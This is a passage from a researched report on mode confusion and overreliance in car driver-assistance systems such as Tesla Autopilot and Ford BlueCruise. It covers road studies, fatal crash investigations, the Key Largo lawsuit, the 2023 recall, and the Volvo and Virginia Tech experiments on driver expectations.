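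Ford's slides show eight states for cruise control alone. It can be off, on standby, active or overridden, or work as ordinary cruise control that ignores other vehicles. The other three states apply when the car has followed another vehicle to a stop. In one, the car stays put. In another, the driver can press a button or the accelerator to continue. In the third, available only on some models and highways, the car can set off by itself within about 30 seconds of stopping. BlueCruise can steer in hands-on or hands-free mode while adaptive cruise control is active, overridden or stopped. This adds ten states, for a total of 18, without counting those in which the steering is on standby.

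These totals depend on how finely one divides the states, and some of Ford's combinations may never occur in practice. Adaptive cruise control alone is not simple either, but its driver always has to steer, so a mistake about the mode can only be a mistake about speed. With the combined system, the driver could be wrong about the speed, the steering or both.

The combined system can also change modes by itself for more reasons. Ford's troubleshooting page lists lanes that are too narrow or too wide, merges, roadworks, sun glare and outdated maps among the reasons BlueCruise may stop unexpectedly. Many of these involve finding the lane, which a car with only cruise control does not need to do for steering, because the driver steers.

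### Twenty-one other drivers

In two University of Southampton studies, other people drove a Model S with much the same generation of technology as Endsley's car on English motorways. Banks and colleagues analysed videos of 12 drivers who had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems before. Each drove for about 40 minutes with a safety driver in the passenger seat.

Four of the 12 drivers became confused about the mode, five times in all, each time thinking that Autopilot was on when it was off. One driver wondered whether the car would leave the motorway by itself, signalled for the exit and let both hands hover near the wheel. A small movement of the wheel had already switched Autopilot off. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", unaware that nobody had been steering. Another driver tried to start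 Autopilot with the control stalk and let go of the wheel, although the display showed that it had not started. That driver noticed within moments and took hold of the wheel again.

Both drivers made the more dangerous kind of mistake, because a car with nobody steering can leave its lane within seconds. When cruise control switches off, the car normally slows down, which gives a confused driver some extra time unless the traffic ahead is braking.

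Five confusions in about eight hours of driving is a high rate, but it doesn't show how often drivers get confused on an ordinary trip. The original experiment studied changes of control, so drivers had to give up and resume control repeatedly. Heikoop and colleagues put the number of handbacks at about 12 per person. But the analysts defined mode confusion by what drivers said about the mode, so they could easily have missed drivers who were confused but said nothing.

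Eleven of the 12 drivers took their hands off the wheel for a minute or more at least once, which triggered a message to hold it. Drivers didn't respond to seven of the 20 messages within 15 seconds, so a tone sounded. One driver, who had been watching the road but not the display, seemed confused by the tone and put both hands back only after the safety driver stepped in. Banks and colleagues see a paradox here, since Autopilot can free drivers to look outside more, but drivers who glance at the instruments less are less aware of what the car is doing. They estimated the hands-free time at 21.75 minutes in total, but the true figure is probably higher because they counted only the minute before each message and the 15 seconds before each tone.

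Drivers also differed in how far they trusted the car. One said it was easy to get used to. Another drove without Autopilot for the rest of the trip after getting a collision warning about a car waiting to turn right, a situation that would not have worried a manual driver. Both were judging from a single short drive.

Banks and colleagues concluded that carmakers should leave the driver in charge of either speed or steering, or build a car that needs no driver supervision. Their study can't show that the first option is safer, because nobody in it drove with adaptive cruise control alone. The Leeds simulator experiment gives that option stronger support, since drivers there rarely watched films when they still had to steer.

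Heikoop and colleagues tested nine car-company employees who had advanced driver training but had never used Autopilot. In March 2016, the participants followed another car along the M40, M42 and M5 on two drives of about half an hour each. Their average workload was 21% on the first drive and 16% on the second. Endsley's ratings of 1.3 and 1.0 out of 5 correspond to 26% and 20%, so her low and falling workload does not seem unusual, though the two scales may not be equivalent. On one of the drives, participants also had to press a button at every bridge. On average they pressed it at 88% of the bridges, but one person did so at only 47%.

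The nine drivers took control from Autopilot 13 times. Six takeovers happened because Autopilot failed to anticipate a vehicle merging in front, and two because it followed the wrong line at an exit. In two others the driver did not trust Autopilot, and in one it disengaged unexpectedly. Both speed control and steering thus gave drivers reasons to intervene, even on a motorway outside rush hour with a car to follow.

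To change lanes automatically, the driver had to signal while holding the wheel firmly enough for the car to detect it. Drivers often turned the wheel slightly in doing so, which switched Autopilot off and left them to finish the lane change by hand. The car could measure only the force on the wheel, and a driver following its instructions could produce the same force as one who wanted to take over. Drivers made 33 of their 70 lane changes manually, and Heikoop and colleagues suspect that this problem was part of the reason.

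### Three Model 3 cars that behaved differently

A driver who knows every rule in the manual still needs the car to follow those rules consistently. At Duke University, Bauchwitz and Cummings tested whether it does in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020). They rented three 2018 Model 3s through a car-sharing service and had the same person drive all three on a North Carolina highway and a closed track.

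On the highway, each car made ten runs of 5.2 miles at 70 mph. The driver kept both hands off the wheel until a message requested a slight turning force, then moved the wheel a few degrees each way until the message disappeared. Based on Tesla's documentation, a request should have appeared about every 25 seconds at that speed, but the average interval was just over 30 seconds in all three cars. In five of 149 cycles, Autopilot shut off after the driver responded to the request, returning control with two chimes. Drivers in England encountered the same conflict. At one request every 30 seconds, this rate would mean a shutoff about every 15 minutes, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

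The second car also drove unsafely in seven of its 23 cycles, while the other two never did. On the track, the researchers painted a yellow line that shifted the right-hand lane to the left, as at roadworks, and blocked the old lane with traffic cones. The cars approached at 25 mph with Autopilot on. The first and third cars avoided the cones in all ten of their runs, but the second never did in its ten runs.

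Bauchwitz and Cummings had expected every car to alert the driver as soon as it reached the lane shift, but in 47% of the runs there was no alert. The alerts were also a poor sign of danger. The two cars that avoided the cones gave an alert in 13 of their 20 runs, while the car that headed for the cones gave one in only three of its ten. That difference could be due to chance, but a driver who waited for an alert in the car that headed for the cones would have hit them in most of its runs.

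The cars performed best on the sharpest curves, with a driver who ignored all requests to take over, and worst on apparently simpler tasks such as detecting that the car was leaving its lane. The lane-departure test used adaptive cruise control without Autosteer, so the car was supposed to correct a drift but not steer continuously. A driver who had seen the car handle a tight bend could reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to correct a simple drift.

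Three cars are too few to estimate how much Teslas vary, and the driver was only pretending to be distracted. But the tests suggest that experience with one Model 3 may mislead drivers about another, a problem Endsley could not have found with a single car. Bauchwitz and Cummings warn that software updates can introduce hidden faults, so experience could mislead drivers even about their own car.

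### One driver and old software

Endsley's study shows that a well-informed driver sometimes misunderstood the car, but not how many drivers do or how often. Because she specialized in these problems, she may have noticed misunderstandings that another owner would have dismissed, or avoided some that would have confused other drivers.

The Southampton studies make it unlikely that Endsley's difficulties were peculiar to her. But their 21 drivers were new to the car, and might have made fewer mistakes with practice. Heikoop and colleagues also cite a survey of Tesla owners by Dikmen and Burns, in which 62% of Autopilot users had seen the car do something unexpected at least once. Most of these people had presumably chosen the car and driven it regularly. They reported frequent failures, such as undetected lanes, but did not consider them risky. The survey supports Endsley's finding that the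 system surprised its users, though not every surprise is a mode confusion.

The age of the software matters more for some findings than for others. The exact amount of hands-free driving in the study by Banks and colleagues is a poor guide to newer cars, because the drivers they filmed got their first hands-on message after 60 seconds, about twice as long as the Model 3 drivers waited in 2020. According to Tesla's manual, a cabin camera may now also check the driver's hands.

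The interaction between speed control and steering has changed less. According to Tesla's 2018 manual for the Model 3, cruise control already stayed on when the driver cancelled Autosteer by steering. Autoevolution reported that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, later criticised the Model 3 for resisting the driver's steering and then disengaging, whereas some other designs let the driver and the car steer together. The newer manual still describes a similar handover, in which a light force on the wheel shows that the driver is present and a stronger one switches Autosteer off.

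With the Single Click setting, steering by hand turns off both Autosteer and cruise control, so the driver isn't left with cruise control alone. But Tesla requires Double Click for using cruise control without Autosteer. Drivers who switch between cruise control alone and cruise control with Autosteer have the most need to remember which they are using, yet they must choose the setting that leaves cruise control running when they take the wheel. If two people share a car and prefer different settings, the same turn of the wheel may stop only Autosteer on one trip and both systems on the next.

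## Tesla crashes in Williston, Mountain View and Key Largo

In three fatal Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019, Autopilot controlled speed and steering for much of each trip, and the driver did not brake before the impact. The cars logged speed, steering and pedal use, so investigators could reconstruct what Autopilot and the driver were doing before each crash, even when the driver had died or had not noticed what was happening.

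### A truck crossing the road at Williston

In May 2016, a Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. A witness saw the car come over a rise before the truck began to turn, so the truck was not in the way for all of that time. The NTSB still concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

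Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times in that period, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of it. The car detected hands by measuring turning force on the wheel, so it may have missed some very light contact. At that speed, the software allowed between one and five minutes without detecting hands before it displayed a message to hold the wheel, and a brief touch restarted the count. The message appeared seven times. The driver waited until a chime sounded on six of those occasions, but he always responded before the second, louder chime, so he seems to have learned how little the system required.

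The driver's last input was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The car covered more than two miles in that time. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or a laptop, though damage made the results inconclusive for his phone and one of his laptops.

Neither adaptive cruise control nor Autosteer malfunctioned. Autosteer held the lane on a straight road, and cruise control held the set speed because there was no vehicle to follow. The car also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a collision is imminent, but Tesla had designed it for vehicles ahead in the same lane. None of the manufacturers NHTSA contacted had designed their systems to brake for crossing traffic.

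The driver was therefore the only safeguard against a crossing truck, and for nearly two minutes he had no steering or pedal work that required him to watch the road. With adaptive cruise control alone, he would have had to steer for those two miles. He might still have failed to see the truck, but he could hardly have ignored the road for that long.

The two federal agencies reached different conclusions. NHTSA tested the car's crash-avoidance systems and found no defect in their design. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The NTSB also faulted the design for letting him stay disengaged for so long. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the car let him use it on a road crossed by side roads, at any speed up to 90 mph. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers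 restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

After the Williston crash, Tesla made Autopilot warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel, but did not restrict it to the roads it was designed for. In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing another Florida highway, again killing the driver.

### The last eight seconds at Mountain View

The truck in the Williston crash came from outside the car's lane. In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and then accelerated it towards a barrier.

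A 38-year-old software engineer was driving a Model X to work on US Highway 101. The lane to his left was about to split off as an exit. A gore, a triangle of pavement between two white lines, separated that lane from his and widened until it reached a concrete barrier. A crash attenuator, which collapses to absorb an impact, normally shielded the end of the barrier, but another car had wrecked it 11 days earlier. The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, 10 mph over the limit, with the shortest following distance.

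The table shows readings from the car's log, which the NTSB published in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The steering figures are steering wheel angles.

| Seconds to impact | Speed | Distance to attenuator | Gap to vehicle ahead | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.9 | 64.3 mph | 748 ft | 84 ft | 0.3° left |
| 6.9 | 64.2 mph | 654 ft | 84 ft | 1.6° left |
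| 5.9 | 64.1 mph | 560 ft | 82 ft | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 63.1 mph | 466 ft | 80 ft | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 mph | 375 ft | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 62.4 mph | 284 ft | None detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 mph | 190 ft | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 mph | 92 ft | None detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 70.8 mph | 0 ft | No reading | No reading |

At first the Model X was following a sedan, which kept it at about 64 mph, below its set speed.

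Autosteer turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore, 5.9 seconds before the crash. The NTSB could not establish exactly why, but attributed the movement to limitations in the software that interpreted the camera images. Tesla's engineers thought that Autosteer had briefly lost track of the lane or had picked up a stronger line on the far side of the gore. The nearer line, which marked the left edge of the car's lane, was worn. Electrek (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, put the start of the left turn at seven seconds before the crash. The final log shows a slight turn at about that point and the main turn a second later.

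Autosteer then nearly straightened the wheel. By 3.9 seconds, the car was fully inside the gore and about midway between its two lines. Autosteer was probably treating the gore as a lane, and it gave no warning.

The sedan had stayed in the lane the Tesla left. About 3.9 seconds before impact, adaptive cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate towards 75 mph. The car hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph. The driver did not brake or steer. Passers-by pulled him out before the car burned, but he died in hospital.

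Each system followed its own rule. Autosteer kept the car between two lines, and adaptive cruise control returned to the set speed when it detected nothing to follow. Autosteer chose the wrong lines, which caused cruise control to speed up. A car that stops detecting the vehicle ahead just after moving sideways may have left its lane, so accelerating is risky until something confirms that the new path is a road. Cruise control evidently sped up without checking this.

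With adaptive cruise control alone, the driver would have been steering, and the car would have stayed behind the sedan as long as he kept to his lane. If Tesla had allowed Autosteer without cruise control, the car could still have entered the gore, but it would not have accelerated unless the driver pressed the pedal.

The acceleration made the crash more severe but hardly changed the time available to prevent it. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so going from 61.9 to 70.8 mph increased it by about 31%. At a steady 61.9 mph, the car would have reached the attenuator only about a quarter of a second later. The acceleration could also have misled a driver who wasn't looking at the road, because drivers who use adaptive cruise control are used to their car speeding up when traffic clears.

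The same pattern can occur without a steering error. In January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. Tesla's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle in this situation, particularly above 50 mph. Cruise control responded in the same way at Mountain View, but there autosteer had created the situation by moving the Tesla out from behind the vehicle ahead.

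### A driver who knew about the fault

The Mountain View driver knew that Autopilot could steer towards the gore. His family and a friend told investigators that it had done so repeatedly. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB found two probable instances in the car's log, one that morning and one in February. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds.

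On the day of the crash, a strategy game was open on the driver's phone, and its data use was consistent with online play. According to phone logs, the game was active during his commute every day that week, including the morning of the earlier near miss. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone at impact, but concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

He therefore understood this fault but was not watching the road when it recurred. Better instructions about Autosteer's limits would probably not have saved him. His earlier corrections may even have reassured him that he could catch the mistake in time, though the records don't show what he thought.

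The hands-on alerts didn't help either. Because he was following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph, the first alert would have come after three minutes without detectable force on the wheel. The car went from its lane to the barrier in about six seconds. It had detected no force on the wheel for 34% of the time Autopilot was on during the trip, compared with about 99% at Williston. By that measure he was supervising far better than the Williston driver, which shows that wheel force is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking.

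Neither the collision warning nor automatic emergency braking responded, because Tesla had not designed them to detect a crash attenuator. NHTSA's tests of such systems at the time used only vehicles as targets and went no faster than 45 mph.

The NTSB named Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction and overreliance as the probable cause of the Mountain View crash, and the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. Another driver had wrecked the attenuator in an earlier crash, and survived hitting it at more than 75 mph.

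In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands were off the wheel when the car detected unusual lane lines, or detected neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. This suited the failure better than a three-minute timer, but the software would still have had to recognise that something was wrong with the lines. The NTSB did not know whether the change would have prevented the crash.

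### A foot on the accelerator at Key Largo

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. Near the end of the trip, he was on a two-lane road in Key Largo that ended at a T-intersection, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He had dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Electrek reports that the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

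McGee was also pressing the accelerator. Pressing it stops a Tesla's cruise control from braking but leaves Autosteer on (as in the table of mode interactions in the previous section). According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, both sides accepted that Autopilot stayed engaged with the pedal 20% of the way down and that McGee had not pressed it further.

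The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning of them, and its emergency brakes never came on. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot shut off without recording a cause and displayed a visual alert. At 62 mph, the car covered about 150 feet in that time, and a driver looking for a phone on the floor was unlikely to see the alert.

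Cruise control did not brake because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, but that may not be why the emergency brakes stayed off. The Tahoe was beyond the end of the road, not in the car's lane, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have included automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. If the car lacked that ability, it might not have braked for the Tahoe even if McGee had taken his foot off the accelerator.

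McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected it to warn him (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). His mistake differed from the one at Mountain View because he was wrong about what his car would do. By the definitions at the start of this report, he was also out of the loop while partly in control of the car. He was setting its speed with his foot and, according to Tesla's supporters, steering with one hand, but he was not watching the road.

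### The verdict and the appeal

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case went to a federal jury in Miami. On August 1, 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against the company, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury held McGee primarily responsible. It assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported, and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

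The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features it lacked: geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about the dangers of relying on Autopilot. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, called the crash a case of shared responsibility in a statement quoted by Newsio (2025).

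Tesla says that McGee alone caused the crash and that it tells drivers to stay attentive. Before the trial, according to the legal-study site Quimbee, it pointed to the owner's manual and to messages shown when a driver starts Autopilot, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time. When it asked the judge to set aside the verdict, Tesla argued that a safety feature can embolden a few reckless people and still protect far more drivers, Newsio reported.

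The 2017 Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and a driver had to acknowledge several before using Autosteer for the first time. The Mountain View driver's wife also remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, and he had seen the fault himself. Warnings set out what drivers are supposed to do, which matters when deciding who was responsible for a crash, but they do much less to keep someone watching the road when nothing has gone wrong for half an hour.

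In July 2026, business groups supported Tesla's appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the three missing features were not standard at the time, and that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by steering and accelerating. They added that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision.

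The point about unnecessary braking is serious, since a car on a bend often points at objects beside the road. The argument from industry custom is weaker for the other two features. In its report on Williston, the NTSB had already described a camera that watched the driver in the 2018 Cadillac CT6. The agency had also recommended in 2017 that Tesla restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions and find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. In 2020, it classified Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. Federal law doesn't allow NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the jury could not rely on these findings directly.

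The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

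### The accelerator again, in Katy, Texas

In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found in its preliminary report that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Both drivers overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, but McGee pressed it no more than a fifth of the way. Drivers often press it lightly to go a little faster than cruise control allows, and may easily forget that this also stops cruise control from braking. A full press, as in Katy, demands maximum acceleration. The driver could have done this deliberately or mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The word "overrode" describes the car's response to the pedal, not what the driver intended or understood. Katy is therefore weaker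 evidence of an out-of-the-loop problem than Key Largo, where the driver was looking for his phone.

### The 2023 recall and Autosteer's availability

In its report on Mountain View, the NTSB criticised NHTSA for not thoroughly investigating how drivers misused Autopilot. NHTSA opened a broader investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. The investigation led to a recall of more than two million cars in December 2023, covering nearly every Tesla with Autosteer in the United States. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall.

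When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

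The 111 accidental shutoffs suggest that the mode confusion seen in the English motorway studies also causes crashes. But NHTSA did not compare these crashes with miles driven, so the data don't show how often they happen per mile or how Autosteer compares with adaptive cruise control alone.

Tesla carried out the recall with a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. The update also added checks on drivers when they used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The NTSB had recommended since 2017 that Tesla confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for, but the update did not do this.

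In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It cited its own test results and crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada, though existing owners kept it. The new cars came with adaptive cruise control, and buyers who also wanted automatic steering had to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that still required the driver to watch the road. Buyers who didn't pay for it got the arrangement that Banks and colleagues had recommended on safety grounds, in which the car controls its speed and the driver steers.

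## A Volvo test-track experiment in which attentive drivers still crashed

The Mountain View driver knew that his car might steer towards the barrier, but he wasn't watching when it did. Drivers can also watch a hazard approach and wrongly expect the car to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports this in tests with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation.

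### Half an hour behind another Volvo

The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. Special software steered the car and kept it at a constant distance behind another XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). There was no other traffic. Participants could steer or brake at any time, and a backup driver sat behind them.

After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later worked out the timing from video. Drivers could first see the object from a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the lead car hid it again about three seconds later. When the lead car swerved, drivers were about three seconds and 60 metres from the object.

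Victor and colleagues first tested 30 drivers who got only brief instructions. They told them that the car could drive itself for the whole trip, but that they should supervise it and keep their hands off the wheel. In this group, the car braked for the object by itself. Only six drivers steered, and only one did so before the car began to brake. Eleven drivers had looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

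The other 76 drivers got more help, but their car did not brake for the object or warn them about it. Sixteen read a two-page manual that stressed their duty to supervise. The remaining 60 took a half-hour class, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they watched a video of a driver steering around one. All 76 got a reminder on the display if they looked away for too long. Half of those who took the class also had to hold the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

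| Instructions | Reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Watch the road | Bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class | Watch the road | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Watch the road | Car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Class | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Car | 15 | 5 (33%) |

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who took the same class but could let go. No difference between conditions was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from holding the wheel.

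The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers with reminders looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the 30 drivers without them. But among drivers who took the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers looked ahead continuously for the last two seconds.

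### What the drivers were waiting for

In interviews, 11 of the 16 class-trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. "At first I thought, no it might handle this," one of them said. A driver from the group with the manual described being "almost on my way to steer" but thinking the car would avoid the bag. Pipkorn and colleagues cite further interview results in which 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, despite having been told about its limits.

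Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. They compare it to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other, so it lands between them.

The timing of drivers' reactions supports this account. Pipkorn and colleagues compared 46 drivers who said afterwards that they had highly trusted the car to handle the object with 26 who reported low trust. The high-trust drivers noticed something unusual just as early as the low-trust drivers, but waited longer to act on it. Both groups typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds.

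Pipkorn and colleagues suggest this has to do with looming, the accelerating growth of an object's image as the car approaches it. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more looming before concluding that something is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured what the drivers were predicting from moment to moment.

Some drivers may also have looked at the object without registering it. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it before the lead car swerved, although their eyes were on the road ahead when it first became visible. Victor and colleagues think wrong predictions explain the crashes better than failures of perception. Both explanations could be true for these ten drivers, since someone who notices an object late has less time to realize the car won't avoid it.

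### Eyes, hands and the loop

Until they steered, these drivers were at best on the loop, because resting both hands on a wheel that the car is turning is not physical control. It is harder to decide whether they were monitoring. Merat and colleagues define monitoring to include understanding the automation, so a driver who misjudges the car can count as at least partly out of the loop.

Victor and colleagues object that such definitions mix attention with understanding, and their results are a good reason to consider the two separately. A driver can see the bag, recognise it as a hazard and know that the car will reach it in three seconds, yet still wrongly expect the car to steer around it. A camera can show where the driver is looking and a sensor can detect hands on the wheel, but neither can detect that mistake. They are imperfect measures of whether the driver is ready to act, because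 readiness also depends on the driver knowing that he or she has to act.

Drivers' gaze over the whole trip was more informative than their gaze just before the crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed 54 of the same drivers and linked crashing to three patterns of behaviour: looking at the road too little, keeping the eyes unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. Seventy percent of the drivers who crashed looked at the road too little. An alert based only on time spent looking away would miss a driver who stares straight ahead.

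Holding the wheel may still help with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a driver whose hands are on the wheel might resist a sudden steering error by reflex, whereas avoiding a bag requires a decision. They cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers responded more successfully to a lane drift if the car made them hold the wheel after they ignored visual reminders. The Mountain View driver's two earlier near misses fit this pattern, because his hands were on the wheel both times.

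### Trust after a nearly faultless drive

On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the object at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided it. All 21 crashes happened to drivers in the high-trust group. But drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just steered around a bag has good reason to report low trust, so the ratings don't prove that trust caused the crashes.

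Several drivers said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance from the car in front so well. One said it had braked correctly for the lead car all along. None of this is evidence that the car can detect a stationary object. Sullivan and Flannagan's drivers seem to have reasoned similarly when they rated cruise control more highly in a car that steered continuously. When the two systems are combined, good steering and good speed control can each lead drivers to trust the car with a task that neither system performs. But the Volvo experiment can't show how much the steering contributed, because nobody in it drove with adaptive cruise control alone.

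Even an obvious failure did not reliably correct drivers' expectations. Halfway through the drive, the 16 drivers with the manual had their car drift into the next lane. Six of them did nothing, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience with one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that the drivers had regained their trust by then. The drift may also have misled the drivers who did nothing, because they saw the car correct its own mistake.

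Cars on sale make mistakes more often than this prototype did. Collision Repair Mag reports a test of driver-assistance systems in which notable events, such as a poor response to a vehicle cutting in, occurred every 6.7 minutes with hands-on systems and every 20.1 minutes with hands-off systems. Frequent mistakes give drivers a reason to stay sceptical. As systems improve, drivers will have less reason to doubt them, and their situation will become more like that of the Volvo participants.

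### Changing what drivers expect in Virginia

The Volvo drivers formed much of their trust on the road. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) tested whether what people hear about a system beforehand also affects how they use it. The researchers, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, recruited 96 drivers and modified an Infiniti Q50 so that its steering could work well or badly. At its worst, the car weaved between the lane markings and could not get round curves without help. Adaptive cruise control worked the same way for everyone.

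Half of the drivers heard in a narrated presentation that they would probably have to correct the steering, which might work poorly in curves. The other half heard that the car would handle most curves and rarely need help. In each half, 24 people drove the car that steered well and 24 drove the one that steered badly, so the description was wrong for half of all participants.

Everyone drove about 45 minutes on public roads, then went back and forth on a closed track at 40 mph while texting, watching videos or only driving. On the seventh of 12 runs, they faced one of two surprises, and the car gave no alert. For some, a safety driver in the back used hidden controls to steer the car over the right-hand lane marking. For others, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal another that had braked from 40 to 20 mph.

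On public roads, drivers who expected good steering had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time, however well the car actually steered. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9. On the track, among drivers whose car steered well, those who had expected good steering spent 6.4 percentage points more of their time looking away than those who had expected bad steering, or about one extra second in every 15.

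Neither the description nor the quality of the steering significantly changed how long it took to resolve the surprises. Thirteen drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when an experimenter stepped in. Several did not brake for the slow vehicle although they were looking at it, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". Adaptive cruise control could slow the car in that situation, so waiting was less of a mistake than in the Volvo experiment. Russell and colleagues counted the event as resolved once cruise control had matched the slow vehicle's speed, so for drivers who waited, the resolution time partly measures the car's braking instead of their own reactions.

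After the surprise, drivers kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away less, especially during videos, when the share of time they spent looking away fell by eight percentage points. Their stated trust in the steering did not fall significantly. People can therefore change how much they rely on a car without reporting a change in trust, which is another reason to be cautious about the Volvo trust ratings.

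### Limits of the track and later experiments

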